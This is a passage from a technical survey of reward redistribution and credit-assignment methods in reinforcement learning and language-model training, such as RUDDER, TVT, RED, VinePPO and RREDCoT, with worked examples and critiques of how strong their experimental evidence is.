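SECRET thus relies on the proof by Ng, Harada and Russell, which holds even if the attention weights point to the wrong step. The proof requires the potential to depend only on the state. In a 3D task where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, Ferret and colleagues therefore had to build a state by hand from the agent's position and the key it held. In tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in the final state, which SECRET's formula does not ensure because the last action can receive credit.

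The published 2020 experiments measured SECRET's credit assignment directly. In the grid world, the agent had to activate switches before it could collect a prize. Of the steps SECRET marked as important, 96 percent activated a switch, and SECRET marked 94 percent of all the steps that did so. Agents with the shaping reward learned faster in new mazes, including larger mazes and some with reversed controls.

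SECRET needs saved episodes that include successes. Random play was enough to produce them in the grid world, but in the 3D task Ferret and colleagues had to use 10,000 episodes from an already trained agent. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a separate predictive model, which SECRET and most similar methods require, makes training considerably more complicated.

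### Adding credit and moving it

The methods differ most clearly in what they do to a single episode. Suppose each of them correctly identifies the key as the cause of a reward of 10 at the door. For synthetic returns, let the contribution be 10, with α = 0.3 and β = 1. Without discounting, the agent trains on these rewards:

| Method | Taking the key | Next step | Door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
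| Original rewards | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| TVT | 9 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Synthetic returns | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| SECRET | 5 | −5 | 10 | 10 |
| Reward moved to the key | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If a method adds an extra reward eₜ at each step, a policy's expected return becomes

J′(π) = J(π) + E_π[ Σₜ eₜ ]

The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same if the last term is equal for every policy. Reward redistribution makes that term zero in every episode. TVT and synthetic returns add credit when the agent takes the key and do not subtract it later, so policies that take the key gain more credit than policies that leave it. The invariance theorem for reward redistribution therefore does not cover these two methods, even when they credit the right step.

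For example, suppose the agent could instead open a chest that contains a reward of 12. The chest is the better choice, but an undiscounted agent trained with TVT would value taking the key at 19 and choose that instead. The extra amount has no fixed limit. Hung and colleagues' agent runs three memory searches at once, and each can trigger its own transport, so a single reward of 10 could add 27 to the key step.

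Discounting makes this less serious in practice. At γ = 0.96, a reward of 10 that arrives 450 steps later is worth almost nothing when the agent takes the key. The agent then values the key at roughly 9 and the chest at 12, so it correctly opens the chest. But if the door is only 26 steps away, just outside TVT's exclusion window, the original reward still adds about 3.5. This raises the key's value to about 12.5, and the agent wrongly chooses it over the chest.

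Raposo and colleagues describe the same double counting in synthetic returns. They say it caused no trouble in their experiments because the delays were long and the discount factor was low. They also say other versions of their method would conserve reward, but left testing these to future work. A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly would be a more serious problem.

### Moving reward along a graph of explanations

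*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) combines long-distance links with exact totals. Its method, Explanatory World Models (EWM), uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to analyze a recorded episode. For each event, the model lists earlier events that plausibly contributed to it and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. These links form a graph that connects outcomes to their possible causes.

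A fixed procedure then moves the reward along this graph, taking it from the event that earned it and dividing it among the listed causes in proportion to their weights. If a cause has its own explanation, the procedure can divide that share again. It stops at a chosen depth, or when an event has no earlier explanation, and leaves the remaining reward there. The shares at each stage add up to the amount divided, so the total reward stays the same even if the explanations are wrong.

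One example comes from Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. An episode ends with a reward of 4 for three achievements: collecting wood (0.5), making a wooden sword (1.5) and collecting stone (2). The first stage moves the reward from the end of the episode to these achievements. The second stage moves part of that reward to the actions that made the achievements possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe. Collecting wood gets the largest share because the later achievements depend on it.

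The invariance theorem applies to these rewards if the learner does not discount. Corcoll and colleagues let the learner discount after the reward has moved. This discounting can reverse the ranking of two plans, as in the earlier example with rewards of 12 and 10.

In the main Crafter experiment, all the achievement rewards arrived at the end of the episode. PPO scored little better than random play. LaRe, which learns a proxy reward from scores that a language model defines, did better, and EWM did best at all four episode lengths. In the longest episodes, which lasted 1,000 steps, EWM scored about twice as much as LaRe.

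However, this experiment used only the first stage of the procedure. In the published examples, that stage moves the reward back to the achievements, where the game would normally have given it. The result shows that the language model can largely undo an artificial delay, but it is weaker evidence that EWM can find the earlier actions behind an achievement.

WordCraft, a game about combining items into new ones, is a better test of this. Every method succeeded when the target needed two combinations. When it needed three, EWM did almost as well as a version that used the game's true recipes, while PPO and LaRe barely learned. The recipes follow common sense, so the language model probably knew many of the links already. The paper does not give the number of training runs for either game, or compare EWM with RUDDER, TVT or synthetic returns.

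Tests on recommendations show how much EWM depends on such knowledge. In a simulation based on film ratings, with three runs per method, EWM outperformed an agent that received the true reward after every recommendation. Redistributing reward without changing its total should not beat complete feedback. But the language model also received each film's title and average rating, and a separate model of user ratings scored the final policies, so the credit may have favoured generally popular films. EWM did worse when Corcoll and colleagues hid the film names. In a similar test with short videos identified mainly by anonymous codes, it did worse than an agent trained on the step-by-step rewards.

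Two of the paper's most striking results do not test reward redistribution. In one, a rule derived from EWM's explanations blocked videos that might bore the user. This raised the average return from 3.8 to 6.7, or to 13.2 when the rule covered the whole session. In the other, a streaming service's recommender was trained on a new reward that counted the later events the language model linked to each recommendation. It reproduced the recommendations in past records 3.75 times as often as the baseline. However, this reward was added to the task, so the assurance that comes from keeping the total reward unchanged does not apply to it.

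## How is one outcome reward divided over a language model's output?

When a language model trains on math or code, a checker usually gives the finished answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and gives every token of answer i the same advantage

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

If one of four answers is correct, it gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25. Many versions also divide these values by the group's standard deviation. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one set-up for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

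Equal credit works reasonably well for a single answer, even a fairly long one, but less well for agents. The RAGEN paper, which presents a training framework for agents, describes an "echo trap" in which agents trained with equal credit settle into repeating the same safe actions. Zhang treats this as a failure seen in one study, not as a general law.

### The range of methods

Zhang's survey covers January 2024 to July 2026 and includes 69 of 92 candidate papers. Of these, 56 propose a way to assign credit, and the other 13 contribute something close to it, such as a shaped reward or a training system. Twenty-three of the included papers deal with reasoning within one answer, 40 with agents that act over several turns, and 6 with teams of agents.

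The survey sorts methods by the unit that receives credit (a token, a segment of text, a step or turn, or a whole agent) and by how they calculate it. Some methods sample new continuations, while others learn a value function, use game theory, or measure how much a step raises the chance of success. Still others have a language model judge each step, which Zhang considers the one approach without a counterpart in older reinforcement learning. In CAPO, for example, the model criticises its own reasoning step by step and the training system turns the criticisms into scores, with the risk that the model overrates its own work.

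Two researchers also coded 42 of the papers for the difficulties each method tries to overcome. The most common, in 32 papers, was that intermediate steps are hard to check.

### Reading credit from a reward model

Training on human preferences uses a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons between finished answers and gives each new answer a score. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, obtain token rewards from such a model without training it further. The model reads text from left to right, so its last layer can produce a score after every token. The credit for a token is the change in that score:

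rₜ = R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁…yₜ is the answer up to token t. This is RUDDER's formula, with the reward model's score for the answer so far as the prefix prediction. In the paper's example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the answer begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8. Ordinary training assigns the whole 0.8 to the last token, whereas RED assigns the largest part to "Yes".

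The credits add up to the answer's score minus the score of the bare prompt. If the answer scores 0.8 and the prompt alone scores 0.3, the credits total 0.5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks return-equivalence, but it does no harm, because every answer to the same prompt loses the same 0.3.

Whether the credit goes to the right tokens is less certain. RUDDER trains its network to predict the return, but a reward model is trained only to compare finished answers, which doesn't ensure that its score for a partial answer predicts the final score well.

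*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduced a rival method, attention-based credit, which divides the score R according to the reward model's attention weights αₜ:

rₜ = β · αₜ · R, with a further (1 − β) · R at the last token

The weights add up to 1, so the token rewards sum to exactly R. But the weights are never negative, so every token gets credit with the same sign as the whole answer, and a false statement in a good answer still gets positive credit.

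In 2024 question-answering experiments, Li and colleagues found that attention-based credit did worse than ordinary PPO. With LLaMA-7B as the base model, the average reward score was −0.43 for attention-based credit, 1.46 for PPO and 3.48 for RED. The figures for attention-based credit come from tests by the developers of a competing method.

RED also raised the reward score for the two newer base models, from 3.97 to 5.63 for LLaMA3-8B and from 4.16 to 4.50 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the training maximised this same score. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. In this comparison, RED had a clear advantage over PPO only for LLaMA-7B, where wins minus losses rose from 2 percentage points with PPO to 39 with RED. The margin rose from 12.5 to 13 for LLaMA3-8B and fell from 6.5 to 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. In a test with separate reward models for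 helpfulness and harm, one version of RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, while the share of safe answers dropped from 44 to 37 percent.

Another experiment added random noise to each token's credit and subtracted the sum of the noise from the final token's credit. RED did better than the single final reward even when the noise was as large as the normal variation in the credits. This makes sense for an update that adds up all later rewards, because the only noise left in that total is noise the current token cannot affect.

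### Sampling the rest of the answer again

Training on math usually has no reward model to read, only the checker's verdict. VinePPO (2025) estimates the value of a partial answer by having the model finish it K times and averaging the rewards:

V(hₜ) ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ R(τₖ)

Here hₜ is the text up to point t and τₖ is one of the completed answers. Zhang calculates the advantage by subtracting this estimate from the actual reward. The credit for a single step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. If 3 of 10 continuations from before the step succeed and 8 of 10 from after it succeed, the step gets +0.5.

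The estimate needs no trained value network, and Zhang reports that VinePPO outperformed PPO with such a network on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. The drawback is that it needs many continuations. Detecting a step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, with a standard error of 0.05 on the difference, takes about 200 continuations from before the step and 200 from after it.

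Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, measured how much GPU time this takes on a model with 4 billion parameters. They took one answer to each of 500 math problems, stopped each answer at up to 40 points and generated 20 continuations from each point, which took about 80 GPU hours. The standard deviation of the estimates fell below 0.1 after about 5 continuations. For a partial answer with an even chance of success, it would still be 0.22 after 5 continuations, so most of the partial answers were probably close to certain success or certain failure. Cutting the continuations short saves time but makes the estimates too low, because it discards many that would have reached the correct answer.

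### Credit from token probabilities

A cheaper source of credit is the change in a model's own probabilities during training. Suppose a model has learned from examples of better and worse answers, and compare it with the reference model from which it started. The implicit reward for a token is

rₜ = β · log [ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

With β = 1, a token whose probability has doubled gets a reward of +0.69, and one whose probability has halved gets −0.69. Zhang traces the idea to *From r to Q\** (2024). *From r to Q\** shows that a model trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers learns action values in this form, up to a term that depends only on the text so far. The reward therefore behaves like an advantage.

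PRIME, a method from 2025, learns the implicit reward from outcomes. It trains a separate copy of the language model to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using the sum of rₜ over the whole answer as the score. No one has to label individual steps, because the score is already a sum of token rewards. But how closely that sum matches the true outcome depends on how well the copy has learned to classify answers. PRIME also adds these rewards to the outcome reward instead of replacing it, so return-equivalence does not guarantee that the original objective is preserved.

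ITPO (2026) applies the same principle to whole turns of a conversation. Zhang reports that, in tests on tutoring and recommendation, it was competitive with critics trained to score each turn and used much less compute.

### Shapley values and leaving a step out

SCAR (2025) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It treats each segment of an answer as a player and adds the segments one at a time. A segment's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

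φᵢ = average over orders of [ v(earlier segments and i) − v(earlier segments) ]

Here v is the score of an answer made up of only those segments. In the vault that gives a reward of 10 if both locks are open, the lock added second contributes 10 in either order and the first contributes nothing, so each lock averages 5. Leaving out one step at a time and measuring the drop in reward gives each lock 10, or 20 in all. If an agent finds the same document through two separate searches, leaving out either search doesn't lower the reward, so this method gives both zero, while their Shapley values would again be 5 each.

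Shapley values always add up to the score of the full answer minus the score of an empty one. Calculating them exactly requires a score for every combination of segments, more than a million for 20 segments, so SCAR estimates them by sampling. If it samples complete orderings of the segments, the credits still add up to the right total, though individual shares may be imprecise. More fundamentally, v has to score text with segments missing, and these scores may be a poor guide to how the model would have continued without those segments.

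Zhang rates the evidence for SCAR as limited but suggestive. SHARP (2026), which divides credit between agents in a similar way, reports average improvements of 23.7 percent over single-agent baselines and 14.1 percent over other multi-agent ones.

For agents, removing a turn raises the question of what would have happened next. C3 (2026) credits turn t with

cₜ = R(τ) − R̂(τ with turn t replaced by a default)

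It generally does not run the task again with the replacement, so a language model has to estimate the second term. HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), shows a language model the finished episode and has it generate alternative continuations for each turn. This avoids repeating web searches or tool calls that may be slow or irreversible. Zhang rates HCAPO's results as strong, but warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to tell a good decision from a lucky one. Zhang also proves that a text record alone can be insufficient to determine even whether an action helped or hurt.

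### RREDCoT and the reference answer

Ielanskyi and colleagues apply RUDDER to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Their method, RREDCoT, makes the predictions with the model that is being trained and generates no extra text.

The method first splits the reasoning into segments at simple markers such as line breaks. It then repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair with the lowest combined entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its next tokens, until the desired number of segments remains. The remaining boundaries tend to be points where the reasoning could have gone another way.

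At each boundary, RREDCoT asks how probable the known correct answer y* would be if the model stopped thinking there. One pass over the text gives this probability, which is much cheaper than writing a continuation. The model could also go on thinking, so the method adds the probability of a reference solution u*, a worked solution from the training data. The unnormalised credit for segment uₜ is the change in both:

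σₜ = p(y* | x, u₁…uₜ) − p(y* | x, u₁…uₜ₋₁) + p(u* | x, u₁…uₜ) − p(u* | x, u₁…uₜ₋₁)

A 200-token solution has a probability below one in a billion even if each token's probability is 0.9, so the solution term can matter only on a logarithmic scale. The training runs seem to have used a logarithmic scale.

The estimate ignores every correct solution except the reference, so it is too low. Ielanskyi and colleagues still expect changes in the estimate to be informative, because similar solutions should become more or less likely together. They concede that the credits could be nonsensical for a problem with several very different solutions.

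The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on math problems, with answers of up to 25,000 tokens:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT | RREDCoT minus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | .692 | .850 | .908 | +.058 |
| AIME25 | .429 | .600 | .583 | −.017 |
| AIME26 | .267 | .442 | .475 | +.033 |
| Minerva | .906 | .915 | .935 | +.020 |
| MATH500 | .781 | .804 | .823 | +.019 |

RREDCoT did better on four of the five tests. Each AIME year has 30 problems and the model tried each one 8 times, so RREDCoT's lead on AIME24 is 14 successes out of 240 attempts, and its deficit on AIME25 is 4. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so these differences are less certain than they would be with 240 independent attempts.

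RREDCoT also had some advantages in this comparison. It used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO, and the extra compute could have run GRPO for another 250 to 500 steps. It also used the reference solutions, which GRPO did not, so part of the gain may come from extra information rather than better division of the reward. RREDCoT used a lower learning rate, but GRPO had done worse at that rate.

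In a smaller run, Ielanskyi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the probability of the model's own answer in place of the reference. They compared it with published models that other researchers had trained with GRPO from the same starting point. RREDCoT scored higher on three of five tests, including AMC23, where it scored .800 against .725. On Minerva it scored .305, down from .320 before training.

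The RREDCoT paper also tested whether credit is the same as attribution. Attribution measures how much a segment shaped the text that followed, while credit measures how much it helped to earn the reward. A sentence that introduces the notation may influence every later line without making the answer more likely to be right. Two attribution methods, one based on gradients and one on leaving a segment out, agreed closely with each other. RREDCoT agreed best with the values from sampled continuations, especially late in the reasoning. It scored the same 500 answers in about 0.3 hours of GPU time, compared with 80 hours for sampling.

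Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that weighting tokens by attribution would be redundant, because the training gradient already gives more weight to influential segments. They suspect the same of attention weights. This might help explain why attention-based credit did badly in the RED experiments, although those weights came from a reward model, which has learned something about the reward.

### Does RUDDER's theorem cover this update?

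Ielanskyi and colleagues claim that RREDCoT keeps the optimal policy if its shares add up to 1, and cite Theorem 1 of *RUDDER*. Their update is

∇J = E[ Σₜ σₜ · A · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

Here A is the advantage of the whole answer and σₜ is now the normalised share for token t.

The main run did not meet the condition. It used L1 normalisation, which divides each change by the sum of all the changes' absolute values. Suppose the probability of the correct answer goes from 0.1 to 0.6, slips to 0.5 and then reaches 0.9. The changes are +0.5, −0.1 and +0.4. Their absolute values add up to 1, so the shares equal the changes and add up to 0.8. The shares add up to 1 only if no segment lowers the probability.

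Signed shares cause a worse problem in failed answers. Suppose a good idea raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.7, and then an error cuts it to 0.1. Their shares are +0.4 and −0.6. If the failed answer has an advantage of −0.25, the good idea gets a weight of −0.1 and the error gets +0.15, so applying the formula unchanged would discourage the good idea and reinforce the error.

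The smaller run avoided both problems. It used a softmax, which makes all shares positive and makes them add up to 1, and it measured progress towards the answer the model actually gave. A segment that led towards a wrong answer therefore received more of the blame.

Theorem 1 does not cover RREDCoT's update, even when the shares add up to 1. A learner that maximises the total reward has to account for all the reward that a token can affect, but RREDCoT multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own share only. This is safe when the expected later reward is always zero, but having the shares add up to 1 does not guarantee that.

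For example, suppose a model opens a solution in one of two ways, each half the time. Algebra succeeds in 60 percent of attempts and geometry in 50 percent, so a success has an advantage of +0.45 and a failure −0.55. The opening's share is always 0.5 with geometry. With algebra it is 0.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures, and the rest of the solution gets the remainder, so the shares always add up to 1. The average weight for opening with algebra is

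0.6 × 0.45 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.55 × 0.8 = −0.122

For geometry it is −0.025. The update moves the model towards geometry, the worse choice. With equal shares it would have moved towards algebra.

The same misreading affects the paper's judgement of other algorithms. Dr. GRPO divides by a maximum length instead of each answer's own length. If that maximum is constant, this only rescales the whole gradient, but Ielanskyi and colleagues say it changes the optimal policy because the shares do not add up to 1. Dividing by each answer's own length makes the shares add up to 1, but it gives the tokens of short answers more weight than those of long ones.

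RREDCoT may still be a useful heuristic, since it can direct learning towards the segments that determined whether an answer was right or wrong. The evidence for it has to come from its test scores, because the theorem does not apply.

### Paying for progress at each step or turn

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PAMT*, use almost the same score to train models that reason before translating. After each step of reasoning, a frozen model calculates the log-probability φₖ of a reference translation, and the step earns the change φₖ − φₖ₋₁. Unlike RREDCoT, PAMT gives each token all the rewards that follow it. But it adds the new rewards to the old ones, so the total for an episode with K steps is

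format reward + translation quality + λ · (φ_K − φ₀)

The last term differs between attempts and can change which one ranks highest. With λ = 0.1, a translation of quality 0.80 whose reasoning raised the log-probability by 5 gets a reward of 1.30, excluding the format reward. A better translation, of quality 0.85 with a gain of 2, gets 1.05. Subtracting λ · (φ_K − φ₀) at the end would restore the original totals.

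SPA-RL (2025) applies RUDDER's differencing method to language-model agents. A small network estimates progress after each turn, and the turn's credit is the increase in that estimate. The network learns to make its final estimate equal the outcome reward, so the credits add up to that reward only if the final estimate is accurate.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes the totals exact. Its agents have to agree on plans in everyday conversations. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client presentation, and the private fact is whether she can attend. If she can, Leo should only review her slides, and if she cannot, he should present. A program checks whether the final plan fits the facts, and a language model checks whether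 the conversation supports it. The two checks together determine the outcome reward R, which is between 0 and 1.

The method, PaCPO, runs the conversation in both versions. After each turn it asks the agent, outside the conversation, what plan it would record if the talk ended there, and checks that plan against both versions. The potential is

Φₜ = 0.25 · (1 if the plan fits its own version) + 0.10 · dₜ

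The comparison term dₜ is 1 if the plan fits its own version and the plan from the other conversation does not. It counts only after the deciding fact is available to the agent in both conversations.

Each turn's reward is the change in this potential, plus R for the last turn. The potential is zero before the conversation and at its end. Suppose Maya cannot attend and Leo at first plans to review her slides, so the potential is 0. After he asks and she explains, he plans to present. If the plan in the other version is also right, the potential rises to 0.35, so that turn's reward is 0.35. The last turn's reward is then 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 if the conversation succeeds fully (R = 1), or 0 − 0.35 = −0.35 if it fails completely (R = 0). The totals are 1 and 0, the same as without the extra rewards.

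The final reward is RUDDER's leftover correction. Kang and colleagues use no discounting and train with PPO, which takes later rewards into account, partly through a learned value function. Theorem 1 therefore applies to their rewards even if the tentative plans predict the outcome poorly.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 384 conversations and tested it on 240 tasks. The model passed both checks in 49 tasks before training, 60 after PPO, 63 after GRPO and 68 after PaCPO. It passed both in 59 after GiGPO, which compares turns that start from the same state in different attempts. They point out that identical states rarely recur in free conversation.

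The comparison with GRPO is uneven because GRPO needed more conversations per scenario and so trained on half as many scenarios. PPO is the fairer baseline because it used the same scenarios, number of conversations and outcome reward as PaCPO. PaCPO scored 3.3 percentage points higher than PPO, which is less than the standard error of about 4 points that 240 independent tasks would give.

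## How strong is the evidence that these methods learn faster?

The best results for these methods usually come from their inventors, and the methods often do worse when others test them. Hindsight credit assignment (HCA) did well on its inventors' small tasks, but Mesnard and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues both found that it learned poorly compared with their own methods. RUDDER did worse than randomized return decomposition in tests by Ren and colleagues, and attention-based credit did worse than ordinary PPO in the RED paper's tests. These comparisons may be biased too, since each group had a reason to tune its own method more carefully than its rival's.

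### Hindsight credit on Atari games

In 2021, *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* took HCA from small tasks to Atari games, where a straightforward neural-network version barely learned. Alipov and colleagues found that the hindsight network learned too slowly to guide the policy, and that the updates were noisy because they did not use advantages.

Negative returns caused a further problem. Suppose the hindsight network has not yet learned anything from later states, and gives firing a probability of 0.6 and waiting 0.4 whatever happens next. A positive return moves the policy towards these probabilities, but a negative return moves it away from them until it always waits, only because the network rated waiting as less likely.

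Alipov and colleagues solved this by replacing each reward R with R + γV(s′) − V(s), which is potential-based shaping with a learned value function as the potential. Their working version of hindsight credit therefore depends on a form of shaping. In some games they also had to cap an action's hindsight probability at three times its probability under the policy.

The researchers compared the modified method with A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on 32 games, with three runs per game. The modified method did better than A2C on 10 games, about as well on 8 and worse on 12. On the other 2, it did not improve on random play. The researchers had tuned the shared settings for A2C, which makes the wins more convincing, but they had also tuned the settings specific to hindsight credit on several Atari games.

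Some of the gains came from the hindsight network mostly crediting the last few actions before a reward and ignoring earlier ones. A2C does the same if it counts only the next N steps when calculating advantages. Alipov and colleagues tried this with N between 5 and 20 on five games. On StarGunner, A2C with N = 5 matched hindsight credit, and on DemonAttack the shortened versions beat both hindsight credit and ordinary A2C. On BeamRider, Carnival and NameThisGame, no shortened version matched hindsight credit.

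The extra credit helped in Carnival, a shooting gallery with many easy targets and a windmill that is almost completely hidden. A2C spent its bullets on the easy targets, while the hindsight agent cleared them and then learned to hit the windmill. In BeamRider, however, the network mistakenly credited actions that kept the ship still, because they made the exact later screen more likely, even though the ship's position did not earn the points. This fits the 2023 explanation by Meulemans and colleagues that HCA's later states contain too much detail.

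### Memory and credit assignment

An agent can fail at a long task because it forgets what it saw or because it cannot tell which action led to the reward. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) separated these two causes in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, and they had no redistribution method of their own to promote.

A task's memory length is how far back the agent must look to predict what happens next or choose well. The credit assignment length is the smallest number of steps, counting from an action, after which the best action has earned more on average than any alternative. In the 103-step key task, taking the key earns nothing extra until the treasure, so the credit assignment length is 103.

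The test is a corridor that ends in a junction, with a goal on one side. In the passive version, the agent sees at the start which side is correct. It receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind on the way to the junction, so it gets immediate feedback on whether to keep moving. This version requires long memory but a credit assignment length of only 1. In the active version, the sign showing the correct side is one step behind the starting point. The agent is rewarded for going back to read it only at the end, so it needs both long memory and long credit assignment.

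Over ten runs per setting, Transformers, which can look up any earlier step directly, solved the passive version even when it was 1,500 steps long. LSTMs, an older type of network that carries a running summary of the past, began to fail at 250. In the active version, both failed at 250 steps. Memory cannot explain the Transformers' failure, since they had retained the sign for much longer in the passive version. The agents had also explored enough to reach the junction.

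Transformers had an advantage when the credit assignment length was about 100. Adding layers helped at these lengths but not at longer ones, and four layers did no better than two. A key-to-door task with images gave similar results. The memory result was weaker with images. In a colour-matching task that required long memory, Transformers beat LSTMs only slightly, and both did little better than guessing.

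The networks were small, and Ni and colleagues excluded methods that use Transformers to redistribute rewards. Their experiments show that better memory does not replace credit assignment, but they do not show that redistribution would have solved the active maze.

They estimate that key-to-door tasks and the episodic MuJoCo tasks both combine long credit assignment with rewards that depend on distant events, so better scores on them in earlier work do not show whether credit assignment or memory improved. The 2018 experiments on Temporal Value Transport (TVT) are easier to interpret because Hung and colleagues ran passive and active versions of the same task, and their memory agent needed TVT only for the active one.

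The 2026 reward-delay experiments by Wang and colleagues provide related evidence, though they did not repeat the maze test. In the task where PPO scored lower as the delay grew, networks with memory did no better than a network without any, even though memory could in principle have helped the agent track rewards it had earned but not yet received.

### One decision and fifty steps of noise

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, October 2026) turned the watch-repair example from the RUDDER paper into a direct test. In the simulation, an agent sees one of four brands of watch and decides whether to repair it. It finds out the profit 50 steps later, after random delivery problems that its decision does not affect.

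The simulation's settings imply that a repair earns about 3.5 on average for two of the brands and loses about 1.5 for the other two. The result of a single repair has a standard deviation of about 11, so an agent that only averaged its profits would need roughly 200 repairs of an unprofitable brand to measure the loss of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.75.

Selvakumar's method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action, then uses a statistical test to pick out the parts that the action controls. In all 20 runs, the test correctly found that the agent controlled only whether the watch was repaired. The method then averages the full return for each brand and choice.

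Training stopped when the agent had made the right first decision in 95 percent of the last 750 episodes:

| Method | Mean episodes | Fastest run | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,327 | 1,603 | 10,936 |
| Causal discovery | 1,532 | 1,196 | 7,757 |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If each RUDDER run is paired with each run of the causal method, RUDDER finishes first in only 19 of the 400 pairs. One slow run accounts for much of the causal method's mean, and its other 19 runs finished within 25 episodes of each other.

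That regularity comes partly from the procedure. The method tries both choices at least 60 times for each brand, which takes at least 480 episodes, and half of those decisions are wrong. Together with the stopping rule, this sets a minimum of about 1,150 episodes, and most runs finished close to that minimum.

The result is weak evidence of how well RUDDER performs elsewhere. Selvakumar, the sole author, wrote the RUDDER implementation used in the test and gave its network only 16 hidden units. The redistribution he describes has no leftover correction. The task also suits his method unusually well, because the agent sees the whole state, the state has only five parts, and one decision determines everything the agent can influence.

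The comparison also lacks a simpler baseline, an ordinary Monte Carlo table. The delivery problems have not started when the agent makes its decision, so only the brand varies in the state at that point. The table would therefore average the same returns for each brand and choice as the causal method does. The experiment is good evidence that this version of RUDDER was slower than averaging returns on this task, but not that discovering the causal structure produced the advantage.

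Selvakumar also trained a language-model agent to operate simulated apps, using a related method that gives more credit to turns in which the agent changes an app's data. At the last training step, the agent succeeded in 22 of 48 attempts (45.8 percent), compared with 17 of 48 (35.4 percent) when every turn got equal credit. These figures come from one training run per method, and he presents the result as a demonstration rather than confirmation.

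### How language-model papers test their methods

Single training runs are common in this field. Zhang checked what 42 of the survey's papers reported about their experiments:

| What the paper reported | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A matched baseline that gives the whole episode one score | 40 |
| An ablation that tests the credit method separately | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 |
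| Only a partial match of model, data and budget | 21 |
| A numerical figure for the extra cost of assigning credit | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| Repeated evaluation of a single trained model | 7 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much it contributed. Nearly all the papers ran one, but at least 29 of those 39 did not repeat the training. Two training runs with identical settings can end with different scores, so a small gain in an ablation trained only once may be luck. Repeating only the evaluation does not solve this, because it measures only the variation in one model's answers. Only 1 of the 15 papers on models that reason within a single answer repeated training, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents and teams of agents.

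The budget figures matter because detailed credit often takes more computation, as it did with RREDCoT. Zhang's survey finds no paper that systematically answers whether a fixed budget is better spent on more attempts with equal credit or fewer attempts with detailed credit. It suggests that detailed credit becomes more worthwhile as episodes get longer, but labels this a conjecture.

The 42 papers are not a random sample, and a missing entry does not mean that a method fails. Zhang dropped an earlier list of reported gains, which had included only positive results, because the papers differed so much. Few of the papers on agents use the same benchmark.

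### Delay, noise and decisive steps

The evidence for faster learning is strongest for tasks in which an early decision matters and large, unrelated rewards arrive before its result. TVT, counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) and COCOA all learned faster in versions of the key-to-door task, which has this structure. The result is fairly reliable for such tasks because the three methods use different mechanisms, although each group tested its own method and all three used similar simulated rooms.

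The advantage shrank when the apple rewards varied less, because some ordinary agents could then learn the task too. COCOA's tests with exact action values suggest that a good critic (a learned value function) can also remove much of the advantage. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether the value function or the credit assignment is easier to learn.

Standard methods can fail because of delay even when there are no distracting rewards, as in the active maze. The evidence that redistribution helps in such cases comes mainly from the episodic MuJoCo tasks, whose additive returns suit the regression methods. The effect of delay also varies between tasks.

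A task with only a few decisive steps helps methods that can recognise those steps, but it can also help simple methods. In the watch-repair task, averaging returns worked well because the one important decision always came at the start. For language-model agents, Zhang describes CARL (2025), which updates the model only on actions about which the model was uncertain. CARL matched training on every action with 72 percent fewer gradient updates, which suggests that most steps contributed little to learning. It did not necessarily need 72 percent fewer episodes, and a model can be uncertain about an action that does not affect the result.

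### Tests against hand-designed bonuses

None of these comparisons includes a hand-designed shaping reward tuned for the task, so they don't show whether learned credit works better than a reward shaped by a competent designer. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) also lacks this baseline. It compares a new method with RUDDER, LaRe, PPO with the original late reward, and a version in which a language model judges each step against the whole task instead of the current subgoal.

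The two direct comparisons with shaping described earlier do not settle the question. The potentials in RUDDER's Trace-Back experiment left the delayed reward in place, and Liu and colleagues did not test redistribution without shaping in their simulated health trials.

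## Can an agent exploit a learned redistribution?

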